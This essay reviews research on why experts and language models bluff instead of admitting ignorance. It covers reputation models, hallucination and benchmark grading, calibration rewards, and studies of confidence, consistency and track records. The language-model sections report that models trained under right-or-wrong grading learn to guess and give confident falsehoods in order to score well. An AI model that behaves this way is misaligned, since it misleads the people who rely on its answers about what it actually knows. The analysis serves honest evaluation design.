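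Suppose a firm asks a consultant whether a new product will sell, and there is a 60 percent chance that it will. The firm chooses how heavily to invest, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Backus and Little's model, the decision is worth 1 minus the square of its distance from the right choice, which is 1 if the product will sell and 0 if it won't. If the consultant admits she doesn't know, the firm does best to choose 0.6. This is worth 0.84 if the product sells and 0.64 if it doesn't, an average of 0.76. If she bluffs that it will sell and the firm believes her, the firm chooses 1. This is worth 1 if the product sells and 0 if it doesn't, an average of 0.60.

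### Why checking the answer is not enough

Honestly admitting ignorance can hurt a consultant's reputation. Suppose that half of 20 consultants are good and that two questions in five are answerable. Four of the good consultants learn the answer, while the other six and all ten bad ones do not. If everyone is honest, sixteen consultants say "I don't know", and six of them are good, so hearing it lowers the client's estimate of the chance that a consultant is good from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. Only the four who know give a confident answer, so hearing one raises the estimate to 100 percent.

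Waiting to see whether the answer was right doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A consultant who guesses "yes" still has a 60 percent chance of passing for someone who knew. If she is wrong, the client learns only that she didn't know, which she would have admitted anyway. Guessing therefore gives her an average of 75 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for admitting ignorance.

The client could try to deter her by treating every wrong answer as proof that the consultant is bad. Backus and Little argue that this threat is not believable. On an unanswerable question, a good consultant knows no more about the answer than a bad one and gains just as much from guessing, so the client can't tell from a wrong guess which kind she is. Without the assumption that both kinds would guess alike, the threat can sometimes keep consultants honest. Suppose, for example, that nine in ten consultants were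 good and only a fifth of questions were answerable. A consultant who said "I don't know" would still have an 88 percent chance of being good in the client's eyes, and few would risk that on a guess with a 60 percent chance of being right. Backus and Little consider such outcomes fragile because the client has to assume that people with identical incentives would behave differently. In the example with 20 consultants, the threat would fail anyway, since guessing would still bring an average estimate of 60 percent.

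So every consultant without the answer guesses, and the client learns to discount confident statements. With these numbers, uninformed consultants say "yes" 65 percent of the time and "no" the rest of the time. The client's decisions are worth 0.770 on average, compared with 0.808 if consultants were honest and 0.76 with no consultant at all. Guessing destroys about four fifths of the value of the advice, even though the client fully understands what the consultants are doing.

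### Checking the question

Backus and Little's solution is to check afterwards whether the question was answerable. Only good consultants know whether it was, so the check can distinguish them from bad ones when the answer alone can't. A confident answer to an unanswerable question now marks the consultant as bad. Saying "I don't know" to an answerable question does too, because a good consultant would have known the answer. If nobody could have answered, "I don't know" leaves the estimated chance that the consultant is good at 50 percent.

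| What the client checks | Consultant without the answer | Average estimate if she admits it | Average estimate if she guesses "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | Good or bad | 37.5% | 75% |
| The answer and the question | Good | 50% | 0% |
| The answer and the question | Bad | 30% | 24% |

The bad consultant's guess pays only if the question was answerable and she happens to be right, a chance of 0.4 × 0.6. Her admission does no harm if the question was unanswerable, which is more likely. Both kinds of consultant therefore do best by being honest. If *g* is the share of experts who are good and *p* the probability of the likelier answer, everyone can be honest as long as the share of answerable questions is no more than

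$$\frac{g}{g+p},$$

or about 45 percent here. Above that limit some bad experts bluff, but good ones can still admit when they don't know.

The check can help even if the client never learns the right answer, provided that experts care at least slightly about the client's decision, because experts who care only about their reputations have no reason to reveal what they know. The limit then falls to *g*/(1 + *g*), or one third in the example. With two fifths of questions answerable, bad consultants bluff a fifth of the time and the client's decisions are worth 0.792. If only a third were answerable, everyone would be honest and the decisions would be worth 0.800. Making more questions answerable can therefore lead to worse decisions, because it makes bluffing safer.

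Usually only another expert can tell whether a question was answerable. Backus and Little point out that referees for economics journals already make this judgement when they ask whether a study's data could have revealed the quantity it claims to measure. They also suggest that firms have experts report to other experts instead of assigning them to product teams whose managers cannot evaluate their work. Being evaluated by other experts might also explain why academics, who care a great deal about their reputations, are often careful not to claim too much. The paper does not test these suggestions with data.

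Experts can also avoid checks by saying less. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models an expert who doesn't know how competent she is. She can tell a patient to have a treatment, or to have it only if some condition holds. The condition helps only if she is competent, so including it tests her competence. Suppose she is 50 percent likely to be competent, and the condition raises the chance of a correct decision from 50 to 90 percent if she is. Including it makes the decision right 70 percent of the time. But if the decision is wrong, the estimated chance that she is competent falls to 17 percent. If she keeps her job only when that estimate is at least 50 percent, she is certain to keep it with the simple advice but has a 30 percent chance of losing it with the better advice. She will leave the condition out if the job is worth more than two thirds as much to her as a correct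 decision.

### Language models as exam-takers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also make up answers. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

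The explanation by Kalai and colleagues has two parts. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern. For example, nobody could work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. A program could avoid errors by looking up answers in a fixed list and replying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would imitate the text poorly.

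The second stage, post-training, could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how developers test models. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* on average, while a blank scores 0. A guess can never score worse than a blank, so always guessing maximizes the expected score, whether the model aims for a high score or training selects for one.

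Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 30 percent chance of guessing the right answer to each of the others. One leaves those 40 blank and scores 60. The other guesses and scores 72 on average, with 28 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises its average score when the search fails.

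### Making a guess cost something

The repair is to subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence level *t* and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. The average score from answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than *t* confident. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. The model that left 40 questions blank still scores 60, while the one that guessed falls from 72 to −12.

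Some human exams have penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add two recommendations. One is to state in the question how confident a model should be before answering. The same model can then do best at every confidence level by answering exactly when it is confident enough. Testers can check whether a model does this by varying the level and seeing how its errors change. If the level is hidden, a cautious model will do better under harsh penalties and a bold one under mild penalties, so the ranking depends on a penalty that the models weren't told about.

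They also want these penalties in the main benchmarks instead of in separate tests for hallucination, because a model that improves on one specialised test may lose points on all the others. However, the penalties are the same for a small slip and a dangerous falsehood, and they can't improve a model's estimate of its own chance of being right.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of this kind. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions, written with the help of an AI agent, on subjects ranging from law and medicine to software. The researchers gave models no search tools and told them that it was better not to answer than to answer wrongly. The net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. A wrong answer therefore loses as many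 points as a correct answer gains, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5.

They also report a *hallucination rate*. Take all the questions that a model did not get fully right. The rate is the share of these to which it gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partly correct one or none at all:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly correct}+\text{not answered}}.$$

This rate measures roughly how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. It is not the share of all its answers that are wrong, and it leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 got 39 percent of questions right and had a rate of 81 percent, so it got about half of all questions wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 percent right, but its rate was 26 percent, so it got only about 22 percent wrong. The rate alone is easy to game, because a model that never answers gets a perfect 0. Such a model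 would also have had a net score of 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in 2025.

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11 percent and Command A+ with 14 percent.

The scoring method can decide which model looks best. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the revised test, 68 percent, but its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, below Carbon's 54. Fable therefore answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 70 percent of those it didn't get right. For Carbon, that rate was 11 percent, which implies that it got about 59 percent of the questions right and only 5 percent wrong.

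Models' hallucination rates can fall quickly. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's newest model was the most accurate so far, at 53 percent, but had a hallucination rate of 88 percent. Within a year, Google had models with rates of 4 and 11 percent. The benchmark's questions changed in between, but probably not enough to explain such a large drop. In a comparison from before that change, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A newer model can therefore guess less without giving fewer correct answers, at least when it also knows more.

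Part of Kalai and colleagues' proposal also appears in a general ranking. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10 percent in its overall index of model ability, and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5 percent. If a model gets 60 percent of the questions right and 5 percent wrong, one more guess raises its expected score only if the guess is at least 60 percent likely to be correct, whereas under right-or-wrong grading a guess with any chance of being correct would raise it.

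### Training models to state their confidence

A penalty for wrong answers sets how confident a model should be before it answers, but people need different levels of confidence for different purposes. Someone checking a drug dose may want 99 percent, while someone looking for a half-remembered film title may be happy with 30. If the model gives its confidence along with its answer, each of them can decide whether to rely on it. This works only if the model is well *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence should be correct.

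Pretraining tends to produce good calibration, and later training can undo it. OpenAI's charts, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for preferred answers, and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues also cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), in which Mehul Damani and colleagues aim to train models to reason about their own uncertainty.

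A reward can encourage this in the following way. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*. It earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if not, minus the square of the difference between *q* and that result. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The model gets its highest average score, *p*<sup>2</sup>, by stating a confidence *q* equal to *p*, the probability that its answer is right. Statisticians call a rule that makes honest confidence optimal a *proper scoring rule*. For an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right, stating 30 percent scores 0.09 on average, and claiming certainty scores −0.4. Because *p*<sup>2</sup> rises with *p*, the model should still give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

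The reward must include the point for a correct answer. If it consisted only of the penalty for misplaced confidence, a model could lose nothing by always giving wrong answers with a stated confidence of zero, which would make it perfectly calibrated but useless. An answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, given with 70 percent confidence, would lose 0.21 on average.

### Selection without a reputation

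Experts and language models both guess when guessing is rewarded, but for different reasons. Backus and Little's expert thinks about what the client will believe. A language model can learn to guess without caring about its reputation or even representing that somebody is grading it. Suppose that during training a model answers the same hard question twenty times, guessing in ten attempts and saying "I don't know" in the other ten. If three guesses are right, those three are rewarded and no admission of ignorance is, so training makes the model more likely to guess next time.

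A habit that arises this way may persist after the incentive disappears, whereas an expert who bluffs for her reputation should stop once bluffing no longer helps it. Jackson and colleagues told every model that a wrong answer was worse than no answer, yet in 2025 all but one of the 36 models attempted at least 65 percent of the questions. None got more than 39 percent right. This may be partly because models overestimate how likely their answers are to be correct, in which case they can follow the instruction and still answer wrongly.

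The remedies also differ. Checking answers fails in Backus and Little's model because a client's opinion of an expert has to follow from the evidence, so the client can't simply decide to think worse of one who guesses wrong. For language models, checking answers can be enough, because whoever designs a test can set any penalty for a wrong answer. But developers do have reputations. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that grading without penalties encourages the companies that train models, as well as the models themselves, to attempt every question. A company whose model admits ignorance will rank lower wherever "I don't know" is treated as a wrong answer, so it has much the same reason to avoid those words as a consultant does.

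## Confidence, consistency and track records as signs of competence

A consultant benefits from guessing because clients treat a confident answer as a sign of knowledge. In Backus and Little's model, clients calculate exactly how strong that evidence is. Real clients, voters and jurors use rougher rules. They tend to trust people who sound sure, stick to their answers and have succeeded before. These rules often work because able people tend to be more confident, consistent and successful than others, but less able people can copy these signs.

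### Sounding sure

Confidence is informative when people are surer of what they know than of what they guess. According to Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, the psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells found that an eyewitness's confidence is a useful guide only when she first identifies a suspect. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how it can mislead later, for example when an officer shows a hesitant witness a lineup that contains only suspects and then tells her she has clearly picked the right one. She sounds surer the next time someone asks, and at the trial she sincerely names the wrong person with high confidence, before a jury that doesn't know what the officer told her.

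In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) studied what they call the *confidence heuristic*, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the reasonably well calibrated one.

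This preference may be less foolish than it looks. As Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility*, the two advisers always agreed about which way a stock would go, and both were right 18 times out of 24. The overconfident one only added 15 percentage points. Suppose, for simplicity, that the calibrated adviser is always 75 percent sure and the overconfident one always 90 percent sure. When they are right, the overconfident adviser is off by 10 points and the calibrated one by 25. When they are wrong, the overconfident adviser is off by 90 points and the calibrated one by 75. The average error is 30 points for the overconfident adviser and 37.5 for the calibrated one, so a student who judged them by average error would prefer the overconfident one even with a perfect memory. Squaring the errors, as the scoring rule for language models does, puts the calibrated adviser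 ahead. So observers need a suitable scoring method as well as information about who was right.

### When others can check

Confidence can make people less credible once others see them make a mistake. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), with two experiments that Jarrett describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In the first, 48 students read a courtroom transcript and found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted some uncertainty. But when the witness got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half, they found the confident witness less credible than the uncertain one. In the second, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both had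 been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. This mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure and still be wrong.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they see how well the two match. Children may not revise this assumption. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated informants, but children aged five and six did not.

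Sah and colleagues tested the same idea with real rewards for accuracy. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, then suggested a ten-pound range, and participants could revise their estimates. Confident advisers were 95 percent sure on average and unconfident ones 30 percent. Each adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them, and participants learned the true weight each time. Inaccurate advisers got an average credibility rating of 2.23 if they were confident and 2.84 if they were unconfident. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones were rated slightly higher, at 4.00 against 3.67. How far participants moved towards the advice depended on the adviser's accuracy, but confidence had no clear effect.

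A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants learned how accurate the adviser had been. Some learned this after each photograph, some never did, and some could buy the information. The table shows how far participants moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two.

| Information about accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
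|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. With free information, accuracy mattered more. Accurate advisers moved people 82 percent of the way, compared with 53 percent for inaccurate ones. With no information, confidence had a large effect regardless of accuracy, which made no difference.

Participants gave up one lottery ticket for each check and could earn at most two tickets per photograph. Only 44 percent ever bought a check. Among people with a confident adviser, 35 percent bought at least one, compared with 53 percent of people with an unconfident adviser. Skipping the check makes sense for someone who assumes that an adviser who is "95 percent sure" is right 95 percent of the time, since checking would then seem a waste of a ticket. But it means that overconfident advisers can both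 persuade people and discourage them from making the check that would expose the overconfidence.

People were more cautious in rating advisers than in following them. They rated the credibility of confident advisers at 3.54 when they could not check the advisers' accuracy, well below the 4.41 they gave when they knew the advisers were accurate. Yet they followed accurate, confident advisers about equally far whether or not they could check their accuracy.

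### Confidence that nobody can disprove

Feedback counts against overconfident people only if they have made a claim that can turn out to be false. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people online to choose a partner for a paid test of recognising emotions. Some read statements from two candidates. One was confident that he had done excellently in a practice round, and the other thought he had probably scored below average. The rest watched videos in which the candidates only talked about their backgrounds. One candidate stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke confidently, while the other leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly.

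At first, 68 percent of the readers and 69 percent of the viewers chose the confident candidate. After everyone learned that both candidates had scored below average, only 40 percent of the readers still chose the one who had claimed to be excellent, but 67 percent of the viewers still chose the one who had looked confident. A version with different questions gave similar results.

Tenney and colleagues explain this by *plausible deniability*. Unlike a written boast about a test, a relaxed posture is not a definite claim that can be compared with the score. When they clearly tied the confident manner to a poor performance in a later experiment, it harmed the candidate too. Since the two candidates in the first experiment had done equally badly, participants lost nothing by preferring the confident one. That experiment therefore shows that a confident manner can still help a candidate after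 people learn of a poor performance, but not that people would give up a better partner for it.

### Admitting uncertainty well

An adviser can be honest about uncertainty without sounding ignorant. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, reports 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants rated confident advisers higher than those who said they were "not sure". But they did not mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes, gave a numerical probability, or said one result was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, one exception was that people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

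Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…*, tested whether people are more likely to follow a forecast when it comes with a range. In 12 studies, 17,615 people made predictions, mostly about sports, and saw an adviser's forecast. For example, some learned only that a statistical model expected two football teams to score 45 points in total, while others also learned that there was a 75 percent chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people were at least slightly more likely to choose the forecast over their own when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. This was true whether or not they could see the adviser's past performance.

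The apparent conflict with the finding that unconfident advisers lose influence when nobody can check them may arise because the studies made different comparisons. Sah and colleagues compared advisers who were 30 percent sure with advisers who were 95 percent sure, while Gaertig and Simmons compared a range with a bare estimate with no stated level of confidence. The kind of uncertainty may matter as well. A client who hears "I'm not sure" learns only that the adviser lacks the answer, whereas producing a sensible range takes some knowledge. An adviser can probably give an honest range without losing clients to a rival who offers only a best guess, but she may still lose them to one who claims near certainty and whom nobody checks.

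How people judge an adviser's confidence also depends on how they think. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation leaves little room for doubt.

Overconfidence should therefore do worst where forecasts are precise and results come quickly, as in weather forecasting. Sah and colleagues note that the predictions of politicians and management consultants are often too vague, conditional or far in the future to check. Moore and Bazerman (2023) argue in *Leadership & overconfidence* that in politics this can start an arms race in which each candidate tries to look more confident than the others.

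### Giving the same answer twice

Someone who changes her answer to a question admits that at least one of her answers was wrong. *Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011) uses a two-period model to show why people might avoid changing their answers even when they have learned something. In the model, a person publicly answers the same question twice, choosing between two possible answers each time. Able people know the right answer. Others receive a private signal before each answer, and the second signal is at least as reliable as the first.

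Let *α* be the share of people who are able, and let *β* be the value of being thought certainly able instead of certainly not, where a right answer is worth 1. Let *l* be the probability, after both signals, that the first answer was right. In the equilibrium where everyone repeats their first answer, a less able person whose signals conflict does so too if

$$\alpha\beta \ge 1-2l.$$

Suppose half of all people are able, and that the first signal is right 60 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. If the signals conflict, her first answer has only a 27 percent chance of being right. Switching would raise this to 73 percent, a gain of about 45 percentage points. But only less able people have a reason to switch, so switching would lower observers' estimate of the chance that she is able from 50 percent to zero. She therefore sticks to an answer she thinks is probably wrong if *β* is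 at least 0.91, meaning that looking able matters at least nearly as much to her as being right.

If nobody cared about looking able, consistency would be a sign of ability. Able people would always repeat their answer and less able people would do so 56 percent of the time, so a repeated answer would raise the estimated probability that someone is able from 50 to 64 percent. Once everyone repeats their answers to look able, observers learn nothing from consistency, and less able people ignore the better of their two signals. The manager in Prendergast and Stole's model resists new information for a similar reason.

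Falk and Zimmermann tested this in Bonn with 168 people, mostly students. Participants acting as agents had a minute to look at a text of 1,966 letters and then estimated how many were the letter *e*. They then did the same with a second text, which they knew contained the same number of *e*s. The right answer was 233 both times, and more accurate estimates earned more money. In the main version, a principal saw only how far apart each agent's first two estimates were, and then chose one of two agents for a third task. The principal earned more if that agent's estimate was accurate, and the chosen agent received a bonus of 10 euros. The control version had no principals.

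Three quarters of the principals chose the more consistent agent. The agents had expected this, and their two estimates differed by 17.3 on average, compared with 53.8 in the control version. Without principals, agents whose estimates were closer together were also more accurate, so consistency was a sign of skill, but this relationship essentially disappeared when principals were present. Choosing the more consistent agent was a reasonable rule, but the agents' efforts to appear consistent had made it useless. The published article, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), connects consistency and skill more directly.

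A second experiment measured how much consistency can reduce accuracy. Fifty-four people estimated the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. Before giving their final answers, all of them learned that an earlier group's average estimate was 2,615, and that such averages are often close to the truth. About half had already written down an estimate and knew that the experimenter had seen it. Their final answers were on average 512 peas further from the truth than the others' answers, and they earned less as a result. Only 28 percent of them answered within 300 of the earlier group's average, compared with 54 percent of the others.

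The second experiment was small, and writing down a number may make people believe in it more, regardless of who sees it. Having people write down their estimates privately would help separate the two explanations. The wish to look skilled is also probably not the only reason people are consistent. In a survey by Falk and Zimmermann that did not test skill, 92 percent of students approved of imprisoning a murderer for life, compared with 68 percent of students who had first said whether even dangerous criminals deserve a second chance.

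Falk and Zimmermann suggest that committees can make worse decisions if members must state an opinion before seeing all the evidence. They also note that sticking to an answer stops looking strong when everyone can see that circumstances have changed. This may be why politicians who change their minds work hard to explain what is different.

### Judging by results

People often read too much into results, which may seem harder to fake than confidence or consistency. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked participants to judge medical decisions and gambles. Participants rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome happened to be good, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known. Baron and Hershey called this *outcome bias*. An observer who doesn't know what information a doctor had can reasonably learn something from the result,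 because better-informed doctors succeed more often, but this reason didn't apply to Baron and Hershey's participants.

A long record usually averages out luck, but much more slowly when losses are rare and large. Suppose a strategy gains 1 with 95 percent probability in each period and otherwise loses 25. It loses 0.30 per period on average, yet has a 60 percent chance of going ten periods without a loss.

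Suppose half of all fund managers use this strategy, while the other half use a better one that gains 1 with a probability of 99 percent and otherwise loses 25, for an average gain of 0.74. The better strategy has a 90 percent chance of going ten periods without a loss. An investor who sees ten such periods should raise the probability that the manager has the better strategy from 50 percent to only 60 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take 54 periods without a loss, or four and a half years if each period is a month. An investor who looks only at the gains would see no difference between the two kinds of manager until one had a large loss.

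### Why able managers also pick up nickels

Unskilled managers have an obvious reason to use a strategy that usually looks good. *Nickels versus Black Swans* (Malliaris and Yan, 2008) shows that skilled managers may also prefer such a strategy, even if their investors understand exactly what they are doing. Malliaris and Yan call strategies with frequent small gains and a rare large loss *nickel strategies*, because traders compare them to picking up nickels in front of a steamroller. A *swan strategy* is the opposite, with frequent small losses and a rare large gain.

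In the model, investors fire a manager if the probability that he is able falls below some limit. Able managers sometimes succeed with either the nickel or the swan strategy, but other managers always fail. Suppose that for an able manager, the nickel strategy loses 0.30 on average, while the swan strategy has a 10 percent chance of gaining 12 and otherwise loses 1, for an average gain of 0.30. His investors think he is 60 percent likely to be able and will fire him if that falls below 50 percent.

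How investors respond to a small loss depends on which strategy they expect able managers to use. If they expect the swan strategy, they still put the chance that the manager is able at 57 percent after a loss, and he keeps his job. If they expect able managers to avoid it, a loss convinces them that he is not able, and they fire him. An able manager will then choose the nickel strategy as long as his job is worth more to him than his share of a gain of 0.71. Other able managers do the same, so the investors' expectation proves correct. Both outcomes are stable, but the second is clearly worse for the investors.

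If a manager has a weaker reputation, and investors start out thinking he is 52 percent likely to be able, a single small loss lowers that estimate below 50 percent even when they expect able managers to use the swan strategy. So managers who have yet to establish themselves may have to avoid the better strategy, and differences in returns can reflect how secure managers feel as well as how skilled they are. Contracts that stop investors from withdrawing their money for several periods would help, but Malliaris and Yan point out that managers may offer to do without this protection to look able.

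Their data suggest that nickel strategies are common. They examined 169 months of returns up to April 2008 for ten styles of hedge fund. Four styles, which held more than 40 percent of the assets, had returns significantly lopsided towards large losses. Only one, with 0.6 percent of the assets, had returns significantly lopsided towards large gains. The data do not show why managers chose strategies with these patterns of returns.

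The American housing crash supplies some anecdotal support. Someone who expected it in 2005 could buy insurance against mortgage losses, but had to pay premiums for years before it paid out. Malliaris and Yan note that several prominent winners had used their own money or made a special effort to keep their investors. Investors' moods may also explain why funds that traded convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares, lost half of their roughly 40 billion dollars in 2005. This followed poor returns, but the strategy seemed to have become more profitable.

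### Believing one's own display

A person who exaggerates her ability may be lying, or she may believe what she says. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, since sincere confidence has no telltale signs of lying. *Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested this with 288 people who took an intelligence test. Half of them then learned that they could earn 15 euros by persuading others, face to face, that they had done well. Before trying to persuade anyone, all participants privately estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of a random group of four, and they were paid in a way that made it most profitable to answer honestly.

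People who expected to persuade others put their chances at 62.0 percent on average, while the rest put theirs at 57.8 percent. The difference was barely significant, and it would not have been significant without one very pessimistic person in the second group. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8 percent compared with 54.4 percent.

To find out whether the extra confidence helps, the researchers gave the would-be persuaders a hint about their result that was right three quarters of the time, so chance made some of them more confident and others less. The persuaders then met "employers", who earned money for judging them correctly, and told the employers how likely they thought they were to be in the top two. Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimate by about a third of a point. About half of this effect came from the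 numbers the persuaders stated and the rest from how they came across.

The benefit is small. The extra 4 to 6 points of confidence that people gained from expecting to persuade others would raise an employer's estimate by 1 or 2 points. The benefit may also depend on how observant the employer is. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected sincere confidence to help more with employers who had taken a short course in spotting lies, but they found no significant benefit with those employers.

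Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that participants overestimated their performance when they expected to persuade others. When they could look for information about how well they had done, they searched in ways likely to bring good news, which might be how people become overconfident. The resulting confidence made the participants more persuasive.

Later, Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi studied debaters at international competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. The debaters came to believe more strongly in facts that favoured their side and in the strength of their position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of debate with the other side and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger. The random assignment makes it hard to argue that the debaters had chosen the side they already believed. However,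 the study concerns people's confidence in a position more than in their own ability.

This evidence gives some support to the theory that overconfidence persists because it wins status. Tenney and colleagues describe earlier research by Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore in which overconfident people gained status in groups and had no less status than accurate people even after everyone knew how they had performed. *Overconfidence Looks Good*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study that compared three explanations of overconfidence. A wish to impress others fitted the study's data best, but the study could not distinguish sincere belief from lying.

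But status is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Only half of the people in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiments could be in the top two, so accurate estimates should have averaged about 50 percent. The people who did not expect to persuade anyone were already overconfident, by 8 points in the first experiment and 4 in the second. Expecting to persuade others therefore accounted for about a third of the persuaders' overconfidence in the first and three fifths in the second. The rest might be a habit from a social life in which people are always persuading someone. It might also come from the pleasure of thinking well of oneself, or from a lack of correction. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that a lot of practice with quick, clear feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that life rarely provides it. Police officers, for example, grow more confident with experience that they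 can tell when someone is lying.

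## When being seen to calculate makes a partner less trusted

The observers described so far mostly wanted to know how able someone was. People choosing a business partner, friend or ally also need to know how reliable a candidate is, and being seen to think carefully can make the candidate seem less reliable. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has, although asking is a sensible way to plan one's time. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game that explains the reaction.

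### Helping without checking the cost

In the game, a helper and a partner meet repeatedly. Each round the helper receives a sealed envelope containing a temptation, the amount she would gain by letting her partner down. She may open it before deciding whether to help. The partner sees whether she opened it and whether she helped, and then stays or leaves. If he stays, there is another round with probability *w*.

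Helping gives the helper *a* and the partner *b*. Not helping gives the helper *c*<sub>l</sub> if the temptation is low, which has probability *p*, and a larger amount *c*<sub>h</sub> if it is high. Not helping also gives the partner *d*, a loss so large that he would rather have no relationship than one with someone who helps only when the temptation is low.

Suppose the partner leaves as soon as he sees an open envelope. The helper then does best never to look and always to help, provided that

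$$\frac{a}{1-w}\;\ge\; p\,c_l+(1-p)\,c_h.$$

The left side is what she can expect from a relationship that continues, and the right side is the average temptation. If the partner lets her look and leaves only when she lets him down, she will keep helping only if

$$\frac{a}{1-w}\;\ge\; c_h,$$

because she can now wait for a high temptation and take it. When the value of the relationship lies between the average temptation and the highest one, cooperation is stable only if she doesn't look. There is always a bad stable outcome too, in which the helper never helps and the partner always leaves.

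Suppose that helping earns the helper and her partner 1 each per round and that there is a 90 percent chance of another round, so a lasting relationship is worth 10 to each. The temptation is 2 in nine cases out of ten and 30 in the other, an average of 4.8. If the helper lets her partner down, he loses 20. The table shows their expected payoffs, with the helper's first.

| Helper's policy | Partner leaves if she looks | Partner leaves only if she lets him down |
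|---|---|---|
| Never looks, always helps | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Looks, always helps | 1, 1 | 10, 10 |
| Looks, helps if the temptation is low | 3.9, −1.1 | 20.5, −5.8 |
| Never helps | 4.8, −20 | 4.8, −20 |

The helper would do best if she could look in the envelopes and her partner tolerated it. She would help until the large temptation came and then take it, earning 20.5 on average while he lost 5.8. He therefore does better to refuse to tolerate looking, and once he does, her best choice is to leave the envelopes sealed. A reliable helper in this model may be as selfish as anyone else but still help when the temptation is large, because she doesn't know that it is.

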